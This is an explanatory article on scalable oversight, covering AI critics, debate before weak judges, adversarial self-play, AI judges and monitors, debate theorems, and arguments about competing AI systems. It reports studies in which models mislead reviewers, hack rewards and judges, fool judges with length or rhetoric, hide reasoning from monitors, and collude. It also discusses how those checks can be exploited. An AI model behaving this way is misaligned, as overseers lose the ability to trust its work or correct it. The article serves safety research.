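# Can AI Systems Make One Another Safer by Critique, Debate and Competition?

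## How AI systems are set up to check one another

Companies that build large AI models now use other AI models to check them. One model may review another's code, grade its answers, argue against it before a judge, try to provoke it into misbehaving, or watch what it does on a computer. AI safety researchers study these arrangements because people may soon be unable to check the most capable systems without help. Scalable oversight is their name for the general problem of keeping supervision reliable when the supervised AI is more capable than its supervisor.

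Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually improve it by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers with high scores, or rewards, more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's ratings, usually through a second model that imitates the raters. The reward therefore reflects what the supervisor approves of, and when the supervisor cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones that look correct, training rewards both.

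Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed this happening with computer programs. In a pilot study they found that human reviewers mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. Engineering students, with ten minutes per program, then approved the model's programs about 14 percentage points more often than before the training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write less readable programs, and partly wrong ones that passed the reviewers' own tests. The exact figures matter little now, because the model was small by today's standards and the reviewers had little time, but the same thing can happen whenever a reviewer misses some errors.

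Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the task better. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) explains that it tends to reinforce itself, because training rewards cheating that scores well. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with an AI judge. This is cheap and needs no answer key, but an AI judge also makes systematic errors, and exploiting them to win is called judge hacking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated loop that kept rewriting a prompt to raise its score from an AI judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the loop began wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of them, which kept the syntax valid and raised the score but added no meaning.

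### One hidden bug, five arrangements

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example simple enough to follow through every arrangement. A user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". This looks right and would pass the obvious tests, but "/safedir-private" starts with the same characters, and a link inside the safe folder can point to a file anywhere on the machine. The AI that wrote the function is called the proposer.

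The simplest arrangement adds a critic, an AI that looks for faults in the proposer's work. OpenAI's critic read the task and the function and commented that similarly named folders could defeat the check. A person can then decide what to do about it. How a critic behaves depends on what it is rewarded for. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in code and rate critiques of that code, then trained the critic to produce critiques that would rate well. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used no raters. Its critic was rewarded when a second model, which stayed fixed, corrected its own code after reading the critique. A critic can earn good ratings by merely sounding expert, but a corrected program is harder to fake. In both cases only the critic is trained, and the proposer is neither rewarded nor penalized.

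In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, and one wins at the other's expense. They may defend opposite answers ("the function is safe", "the function is not safe"), or one may propose an answer and the other attack it. The judge is a person or an AI, usually weaker than the proposer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a training method, though many later experiments use it only at run time, to help a judge decide, and train no model on the result. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used the proposer-and-critic form for training on mathematics problems. A weaker judge model, which stayed fixed during training, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

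Those two rewards always add up to one, so one player's gain is the other's loss and the game is in effect zero-sum. A single model played both roles and learned from both, a method called self-play. The hope is that, if the judge is good enough, the proposer's best strategy at the game's equilibrium will be to write a function with no flaws for the critic to point out. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. But the critic is rewarded for convincing the judge that the function is broken, whether or not it is.

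Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and takes the judge's questions without an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as this judge.

An attacker looks for an input that makes the defender fail, and it does not have to persuade anybody. For code, that input is a test. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests for them. The programmer was rewarded for passing tests, and the tester was rewarded partly for writing valid tests and partly for making the program fail them. For example, if a function should only open files inside "/safedir" but checks only that the path starts with those characters, a good tester would try "/safedir-private/keys.txt". Running a test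 shows whether the program's output is right only if the correct output is already known, and *Code-A1* took it from a known correct solution. Researchers call such a known answer ground truth. Most use it only to measure whether a judge was right, because nobody has it for the tasks that most need oversight.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the same game to a chatbot's conduct. The attacker disguises a harmful request, the defender replies, and a classifier decides whether the reply is harmful. The defender gains what the attacker loses. Some requests are harmless but made to look suspicious, and the defender loses if it refuses them, because otherwise it could win every round by refusing everything.

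In the fourth arrangement, an AI judge reads the function and grades it, with no debater or attacker involved. The grade is the proposer's reward, and the judge receives no reward. This is the basic form of RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which Anthropic popularized in 2022 with Constitutional AI. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a variant called self-rewarding, in which the model grades its own answers from 0 to 5 on a rubric such as code security and then trains on the graded answers. A model that overlooked similarly named folders when writing the function may well overlook them again when grading it, and training would then reinforce the mistake with an undeserved 5.

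A monitor checks a model's conduct, whereas a critic reads its finished work. If the proposer is an agent, a model that runs commands and edits files by itself, the monitor reads its actions, and sometimes the reasoning it writes out before acting, and flags misconduct. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate agent approves or denies any action that would take OpenAI's coding agent outside its closed-off working environment. A monitor might well let the file function through if the bug were an honest mistake. It has a better chance of catching an agent that left the bug there on purpose and wrote as much in its reasoning, though *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, acknowledges that some misbehaviour gets past this kind of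 monitoring.

A monitor's verdict usually blocks an action or alerts a person, and doesn't affect any model's reward. Developers can also use the verdict to penalize a model during training. Rogero, citing work by Baker and colleagues, warns that models may then learn to disguise their written reasoning and keep cheating.

### Rival owners, and discussion that ends in a vote

In all five arrangements, one developer sets the rewards for both sides, can read every transcript, and can retrain or switch off either system. No single party has these powers when the rival systems are independently owned. The writer David Brin and the engineer Eric Drexler have contributed to a long argument about this kind of rivalry. Its payoffs depend on markets, courts or armies, an owner may profit from its own system's misconduct, and there may be no judge whom both sides accept. Success with debate inside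 one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that competing companies' systems would restrain one another.

The word "debate" can also be confusing, because many papers on "multi-agent debate" study a cooperative procedure in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and finally vote. The models don't compete or try to convince a weaker judge. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that most of the gain from this procedure comes from voting. With five copies of a small Qwen model on seven benchmarks, voting without any discussion averaged 76.9%, the best form of discussion 73.8%, and a single copy 72.1%.

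They also offer an explanation, which a small calculation illustrates. Suppose each model's belief is a set of weights totalling 10, with 6 on the correct answer, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from models like itself and, for each one, adds one unit of weight to that answer. On average three of the five are correct, so the correct answer's expected share of the weight is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is again 60%. Discussion can make individual models more or less accurate, but it doesn't change their accuracy on average. A vote among independent answers does better, because the correct answer only has to be the most common one.

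The calculation assumes that every model starts out alike and weighs every answer equally. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues, which drops that symmetry and shows that discussion can beat voting if, among other conditions, at least one model starts with an answer that points clearly to the truth. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) also identifies a condition under which discussion beats voting, but finds that models often don't share the information that would produce the gain. Neither the good nor the bad results carry over to debate before a judge, which is designed to give somebody an incentive to object.

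### What the studies measure

Reports that checking "works" can mean that the judge is accurate, so its verdicts often match ground truth, or that the trained model is accurate or honest when tested on its own after training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measures the judge's accuracy, comparing how well a weak judge labels a stronger model's answers after a debate, after a consultancy, and after seeing the answer alone. The judge's accuracy and the trained model's can move in opposite directions. Kenton and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

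Researchers measure resistance to attack by the share of attacks that fail, though most papers report the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. Either figure depends heavily on which attacks the researchers try. They judge a monitor by how much misconduct it catches in use, and the measure has to count false alarms too. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of misconduct flagged by the share of innocent behaviour left alone. A monitor that flags 80% of misconduct and leaves 90% of innocent behaviour alone scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. METR, which evaluates AI systems, argues in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that such scores could inform how much monitoring a powerful agent needs.

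Some of these quantities bear more directly on safety than others. Misconduct caught in use is a direct measure, because each catch is a harmful act that somebody has stopped or at least knows about. Resistance to attack is also a direct measure where the danger is a malicious user, though it reveals little about whether a model will misbehave unprompted. The trained model's honesty would matter most, but it is hard to measure. Kenton and colleagues report accuracy at mathematics instead, and leave open whether debate training also reduces deception. The judge's accuracy bears on safety only indirectly. More accurate verdicts should train better models, but confirming this requires separate experiments.

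### What every arrangement needs

For these checks to work, finding a fault has to be easier than hiding one, and there is some reason to expect that it is. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that writing a correct change to a program takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong takes a good guess and a check. For example, a single path name is enough to show that the file function is faulty. But when they cut their AI reviewer's computing budget, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Elasky and colleagues cite an older finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models become better critics but also produce output that is harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether scale helps the critic or the model being criticised more. In debate, the worry is an obfuscated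 argument, which is a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate.

The judge also has to tell valid criticisms from invalid ones. McAleese and colleagues found that critics invent bugs as well as finding real ones, and a judge who knows nothing about file paths cannot tell which is which from the critique alone. A critic can help by reducing the dispute to something the judge can check, such as running the function on one path. But a critic can also win through length alone. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, before they limited the length of critiques, the critic won on almost all problems by writing at length, because the judge favoured long text. A judge that does well in development may also be less reliable on a wider set of cases. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed exactly with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, and on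 51.9% of the full set of 54.

Finally, the checkers must not share blind spots or cooperate. If two models make mistakes on the same cases, one won't catch the other's errors. OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer use the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure whether it has learned to evade its own checks. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer raises useful objections to AI-written and human-written code.

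AI systems collude when they are meant to check each other but instead cooperate against the overseer's interest. They can do this without planning to. Wang and colleagues explain that when one model writes both a program and its tests, and can see the program while writing the tests, it learns to write trivial tests because the reward for passing them outweighs the penalty for testing badly. They used two separate models to prevent this. But Kenton and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each trained a single model in both roles and rewarded each role only at the other's expense. In Kenton's runs, the critic often conceded at first but rarely did by the end. Sharing weights therefore does not necessarily produce collusion. Much seems to depend on whether the model can earn more reward overall by going easy on itself.

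## What has been proved about debate before a weak judge

Theorems about debate can show whether, and under what conditions, a judge much weaker than the debaters could in principle reliably pick the right answer. They concern idealized debaters and an idealized judge, so they cannot prove that any trained language model will be honest.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules that all of this work builds on. The debaters state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running a debate.

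Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A complete answer would compare beaches, weather and other factors, but the debate follows a single line of objection and reply. A debater that switches to Hawaii partway through loses, because it has conceded that its first answer was not the best. If both debaters are strong, the line they choose is evidence about the lines they passed over, just as a game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was best. The proposal depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in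 some settings and fail in others.

"AI Safety via Debate" studies how much debate could help a judge by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps such an algorithm takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube, which is the usual rough definition of a feasible computation. Alone, this judge can decide only problems that are solvable in polynomial time. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also decide problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find, as in sudoku. If a second system can object and the two reply to each other for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

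The proof takes two lines because it relies on a textbook theorem. Every PSPACE problem is equivalent to asking whether the first player in a game can force a win, whatever the opponent replies, where a win is a final position that passes a test the judge can run. A debate between perfect players therefore settles the problem. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They used it to argue that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the system.

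### A false total of 1,024 numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. A simpler version needs only addition. Suppose the proposer states the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to add a few figures and look up one number. The proposer also states the sums of the first 512 and the last 512, and the judge checks that they add up to the total. The critic then disputes one of the halves. The proposer splits that half in the same way, the critic disputes one of the new parts, and so on until, after ten splits in all, a single number is left for the judge to look up.

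Suppose the true total is 50,000 and the proposer claims 50,007. Its figures for the two halves must add up to 50,007, so at least one is false, however it divides the error between them. A critic that has done the sums disputes a false one. The same thing happens at every step, until the proposer is defending a false claim about a single number that the judge can see. An honest proposer's figures are true at every step, so it wins whichever parts the critic disputes. The proposer therefore does best by stating the true total, and the judge needs only ten additions and one look-up to enforce this. For a million numbers, the judge would need twenty additions.

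The judge has to see the evidence itself, because a debate is useless if the debaters can falsify what they reveal. The one experiment in the 2018 paper met this condition. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The result can fail if the judge predictably misreads particular numbers. Suppose the 613th number is 17 and the judge always reads it as 71. A dishonest proposer can add 54 to the true total and to every partial sum that includes the 613th number. If the critic follows the false sums, the debate ends at that number, the proposer says 71, and the judge agrees. If the critic disputes any other part, the proposer's figures there are true, so the proposer still wins. An honest proposer loses to a critic that knows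 about the misreading and steers the debate toward it. Although this judge reads 99.9% of the numbers correctly, training would reward the wrong total every time, because the debaters choose which number the judge reads. If the judge instead misread one number in a thousand at random, about one debate in a thousand would end in the wrong verdict, and neither debater could make that happen more often.

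### Errors that neither debater can find

The critic in this example also has to know which half is false. That is easy with addition, and the 2018 theorem assumes the critic can always do it, because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, studied such debates by using people as the debaters. They reasoned that a method that gets experts to help laypeople honestly might also work for training AI. Later that year, Beth Barnes reported that debates of this kind had run into obfuscated arguments.

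*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard example in detail. The proposer claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A well-known test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The proposer divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false. But no known method finds such factors quickly on an ordinary computer, so the critic can only guess which claim to dispute. If one claim in ten is false at each stage, the critic has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly six times in a row.

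So the central claim fails here even though the judge is perfect. Letting the critic win by saying that there must be an error somewhere would not help either, because the critic could say the same about a sound argument.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed an unrealistic demand of the 2018 rules, under which the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. With the paper's protocols, the honest debater can always win using a polynomial number of steps, even if its dishonest opponent uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, whereas the 2018 method for debating a simulation worked only for deterministic ones.

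The basic technique is cross-examination. The proposer writes out the whole argument, the critic points to one step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation no longer works, because a critic can find any error by going through the steps in order. To pass off a large composite number as prime by ruling out factors, a proposer would have to rule them out one by one in writing, and it could never finish.

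The drawback is the length of the argument. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later paper, an AI system that submits a large change to a program would have to document why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Kenton and colleagues applied a milder rule of this kind in their training runs on mathematics, telling the judge to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it. The guarantee therefore covers only tasks that have a complete argument made up of steps a person could judge and short enough for an AI system to write out. That requirement may be reasonable for a calculation, but it is much less clear that a doctor's or an engineer's judgment can be spelled out to that extent.

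### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, lets the proposer leave most of its argument unwritten. The critic only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, which is easier than finding the error.

The proposer (the "prover") answers the main question, and the critic (the "estimator") gives a probability that the answer is yes. The proposer then breaks its claim into a few subclaims, and the critic assigns a probability to each. The proposer picks one subclaim and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The proposer then breaks up that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left. In this last round, the proposer gains the gap between the truth (1 or 0) and the critic's probability if it named the right direction, and loses the same amount if it named the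 wrong one. In earlier rounds, it earns rewards in a similar way for pointing out that the critic's probabilities for the subclaims don't fit the critic's probability for the claim they support. The critic loses whatever the proposer gains, except for a small reward that the proposer can earn at the start if its answer agrees with the critic's first estimate.

The false claim about a prime shows why this blocks obfuscation. The critic knows that the number is composite, so it gives the main claim a probability near zero and gives each of the ten intervals a 90% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent because the critic believes that exactly one interval contains a factor. Suppose that a person could check an interval directly, and that the proposer picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. The proposer gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the interval contains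 no factor, and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if the proposer said that 90% is too high. The proposer can't do better because it doesn't know which interval contains the factor.

The theorem shows that an honest proposer can secure a positive expected reward against any critic, however powerful, provided that it knows the answers to all its subclaims and breaks its claims up in a stable way. It also shows that for every dishonest proposer there is a critic that limits its expected reward to little more than it would earn from the questions it answers correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct this critic by playing the proposer against itself many times and correcting the probabilities wherever the proposer exploits them. The critic needs more computing power than the proposer, by a factor that includes 8 to the power of the number of subclaims.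 This term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in the general case the proposer has to break its claims into very few parts at a time.

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn the claim. Suppose that a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it. If two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the majority. This argument has a sensitivity, written ρ (rho), of 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study is enough to change the majority, and the sensitivity is 50. The protocol rejects unstable arguments like this even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

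Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety. They argue that people's judgments are imprecise, so an argument that needs dozens of them all to be exactly right deserves suspicion anyway. That is a fair point about medical evidence, but a mathematical proof fails if one step fails, and one line can make a program unsafe, as it did in the function for opening files inside "/safedir". For software, they answer that the proposer should supply enough overlapping tests that the code still looks likely to work even if the critic doubts any one of them.

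The theorem in its present form is also quite new, dating from July 2026. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and joined the paper as authors.

### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a debate the judge needs to read, since human time is limited. They call this amount the debate query complexity of a problem and measure it in bits, the ones and zeros that make up the question and the transcript. They proved that if a debate before an efficient judge can decide a problem, it can do so with a judge who reads only a logarithmic number of bits. Each doubling of the question's length therefore adds a small fixed number of bits to the judge's reading.

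They get this result by having the proposer carry out whatever calculation the judge would have made from the transcript and write down the result of every elementary operation. The critic points to an operation that is wrong. The judge reads this pointer, then the operation's two inputs and its output, which are one bit each. If the calculation has a million operations, the pointer takes about 20 bits and the judge reads about 23 in all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question a million bits long needs only around 20 queries, however hard the problem. That figure is better read as a minimum, because a longer calculation needs a longer pointer. With a million cubed operations, the judge would still read only about 63 bits.

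The proof again gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the faulty operation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out how much work the judge must do when the critic can't find it. The protocol keeps the stability condition from prover-estimator debate but drops the probabilities. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If the critic can show that the claim is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic draws one subclaim at random, with odds it calculates from how the subclaims support the claim, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim, and the proposer wins if the person agrees with the proposer's answer.

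Suppose that a claim holds if most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. A paper drawn at random from the 66 has about a one-in-four chance of being one of those. Suppose also that each paper's reliability depends in the same way on 99 further papers, and the reliability of each of those on 99 more. A debate that draws one paper at each of the three levels has at least a 1 in 64 chance of hitting a falsehood every time. Running 300 debates would therefore catch a lying proposer about 99% of the time, whereas checking every paper at the last level would mean reading 970,299 of them.

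This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. Here, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever its opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, honesty is best only on average over many questions, and the critic's best strategy depends on the proposer's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats each human judgment as implying nothing about any other. The number of judgments has to grow roughly as the sensitivity raised to the power of the number of levels in the argument, which in this example is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. When every subclaim has to be true, the protocol saves no judgments. For the 1,024 numbers, the sensitivity is 2 and there are ten levels, so a critic that couldn't do the sums would need about 1,024 judgments, one for each number.

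Together, the two results suggest that the amount of work oversight takes depends mostly on what the critic can find. The judge's work is nearly negligible when the critic can always locate the error, but it grows exponentially with the depth of the argument when the critic can only sample. To do better, protocols would have to use some knowledge of how human judgments relate to one another, and so far none of the theory does.

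### Predictable errors and juries

All these theorems assume that the final human judgment is correct. The formal versions model it as an "oracle" that always returns the right answer to a simple enough question. Repeating the debate makes this assumption harder to meet. A person who wrongly rejects 1% of true claims would have a 95% chance of rejecting at least one claim by a perfectly honest proposer over 300 debates. Counting rejections would be fairer than treating the first one as proof of dishonesty, but the judge would then need more debates to tell an honest proposer's 1% rejection rate from a liar's rate of about 2.5%.

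Predictable errors are worse, as the example of the misread 613th number showed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata on judge hacking in recursive debate, where debaters keep breaking a claim into smaller ones. They showed that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win. On their account, what matters is how the judge does on the worst claim that a debater can steer the discussion toward, not the judge's average accuracy.

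They propose juries as a possible remedy, and the example of 1,024 numbers shows roughly how much juries might help. Suppose that each judge predictably misreads 1% of the numbers, independently of the other judges. A single judge then leaves a liar about ten numbers to exploit. If three judges vote, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that a majority misreads the same number, and with five judges the chance is about one in a hundred. Larger problems need larger juries, since a liar needs only one such number. With a million numbers, a majority of the same five judges would misread about ten.

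The whole benefit depends on the judges' errors being independent. If the five judges are copies of one model and misread the same ten numbers, the liar can exploit all ten, just as before. Voudouris and colleagues predicted that shared biases would defeat a jury in this way, and the first tests by Carro and colleagues, on panels of identical models, fit that prediction. It is still unclear how much weight a confident juror should get, whether jurors should confer before voting, and whether mixing people with AI systems helps.

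### What the proofs leave to experiment

A theorem about an equilibrium describes where training would end up if both debaters found their best strategies, but it doesn't show that ordinary training reaches that point. Irving and colleagues identified one way training might fail to get there. Debaters could learn to be honest, stop meeting dishonest arguments, forget how to answer them, and then lose to the next dishonest strategy. Prover-estimator debate requires more of training, because the critic has to adapt to whatever strategy the proposer has settled on. Li and colleagues predict that their own protocol will be easier to train for this reason, but their paper includes no training runs.

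Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could tell from the proposer's average reward whether prover-estimator training had worked, since the reward falls below a known level if it hasn't. This test depends on the critic having learned to play well, because a dishonest proposer could also earn a high reward against a poor critic. A model might also avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Any safety case built on debate has to rule this out by other means.

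There are good reasons to doubt that a real judge's errors are random. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in training. AI judges have biases too. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, for example, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text.

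In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on generated debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side used a rhetorical trick: it leaned on whatever the judge had read first, added length, used jargon, or slipped in a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Separate estimates for the four tricks ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant.

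The researchers kept only those debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an arbitrary piece of rhetoric would probably have less effect. They also gave the tricks to one side at a time, whereas in a real debate both sides could use them and the effects might partly cancel. But the tricks were generic ones from the literature. Training would let debaters search for whatever works best on their judge, and, as with the 613th number, they would need to find only one reliable error.

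## Arguments that rival AI systems would restrain one another, or collude

The debate theorems assume that each debater cares only about winning. Developers can reward a model for winning, but an advanced AI system might end up with other aims, and the companies that own such systems certainly have other aims. Supporters of rivalry think these aims can benefit people, because systems with conflicting aims have reasons to expose one another. Critics think very capable systems would realize that they would do better by cooperating against people's interests. Both sides are discussing systems more capable than any that exist, so for now their arguments depend largely on their assumptions.

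### Brin's case for reciprocal accountability

David Brin argues that for most of history kings, lords and priests answered to nobody, and that powerful people became accountable only where others of similar power had a reason to object. A company's rivals advertise its faults, a lawyer looks for holes in the opposing lawyer's case, and scientists make their names by refuting other scientists. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, calls this reciprocal accountability and says it operates in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. Most people couldn't tell whether a clever lawyer was misleading them, but they can hire another, and Brin wants to set AI systems against one another on people's behalf in the same way.

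*Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) sets out three requirements. The most capable systems need incentives to become separate individuals, because systems that one company or government controls can't be real rivals, and neither can parts of a single system that has spread everywhere. They need rewards, such as memory, processing power or access to resources in the physical world, for exposing one another's faults. They also have to stay roughly equal. Brin suggests that a system that grows more capable and behaves well should earn the right to reproduce, but only by splitting into smaller systems that can compete fairly with the rest.

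A reader of Brin's blog warned that this could start an arms race, and wrote that "competitive games need rules and referees". Brin agreed. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin adds that some entity has to write the regulations, because competitive systems quickly fall apart without them, and that cheats constantly threaten democracy and markets. Brin thinks AI systems could easily divide themselves into independent units but might find it hard to keep those units sincerely competing.

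Markets restrain companies partly because competition law punishes price-fixing, which is often more profitable for rivals than competing. Courts work partly because judges and jurors can follow what the lawyers argue. The history therefore supports a narrower claim than Brin's, that rivalry restrains the powerful where somebody can punish rivals who stop competing. Critics doubt that people could still punish AI systems much more capable than themselves for colluding.

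In updates to the book *AIlien Minds* (2026), Brin argues that confining AI systems instead would select for escape, because some will eventually get out and all later systems will descend from those. But Brin's own scheme could select for deception, since a system could earn memory and processing power by making false accusations that people believe, and the right to reproduce by seeming benevolent. Like the judge in a debate, Brin's referee would have to tell true accusations from false ones.

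### When the advisers' biases cancel

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) state the case for rivalry mathematically. They study a user who consults several AI advisers before choosing an action. The advisers know things the user doesn't, and none of them shares the user's aims. Their aims concern what the user ends up doing, rather than winning the argument as in debate.

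Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the values that k advisers place on the same outcome. The main condition is that some set of weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible state of the facts. In other words, some weighted average of the advisers' aims matches the user's aims to within ε, apart from a constant. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull of the advisers' aims. Nobody has to know the weights, as long as they exist.

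Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from rival drug companies. Suppose half the patients need drug A and half need drug B, and the doctor can't tell which drug a given patient needs. The right drug is worth 7 points to the doctor and the wrong one 3. Each adviser scores the same points as the doctor, but also gains 3 when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug and loses 3 when the doctor prescribes the other.

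| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's score | Adviser A's score | Adviser B's score | Advisers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 7 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| A | B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | A | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B | B | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Neither adviser can be trusted alone. Adviser A would rather the doctor prescribe drug A even to a patient who needs B, because that gives it 6 points instead of 4. But the average of the two advisers' scores equals the doctor's score in every row, so ε is zero.

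If the doctor learns what each patient needs, the doctor and both advisers average 7 points. The advisers' scores always add up to twice the doctor's, so if the doctor averages less than 7, at least one adviser does too, and that adviser would do better by telling the doctor the truth. For example, if both advisers always recommend their own drug and the doctor settles on A for everybody, adviser B averages 2 points and could raise this to 7 by being honest. Therefore, no outcome in which the doctor averages less than 7 can be an equilibrium.

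The first of three main theorems generalizes this argument. If a single adviser that fully shared the user's aims could lead the user to the best action, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse with the misaligned advisers than with that ideal adviser.

Another theorem covers a less calculating user, who honestly reports an estimate of each action's value in every round and then chooses partly at random, favouring the actions that look better. This guarantee has extra error terms and requires the user's information and the advisers' information to be substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. In the remaining theorem, the user tries all the advisers and then uses only the best one. The user again does as well as with an ideal adviser, minus 2ε, but the theorem requires no assumption about the information, because any adviser can win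 the user's business by behaving like the ideal one.

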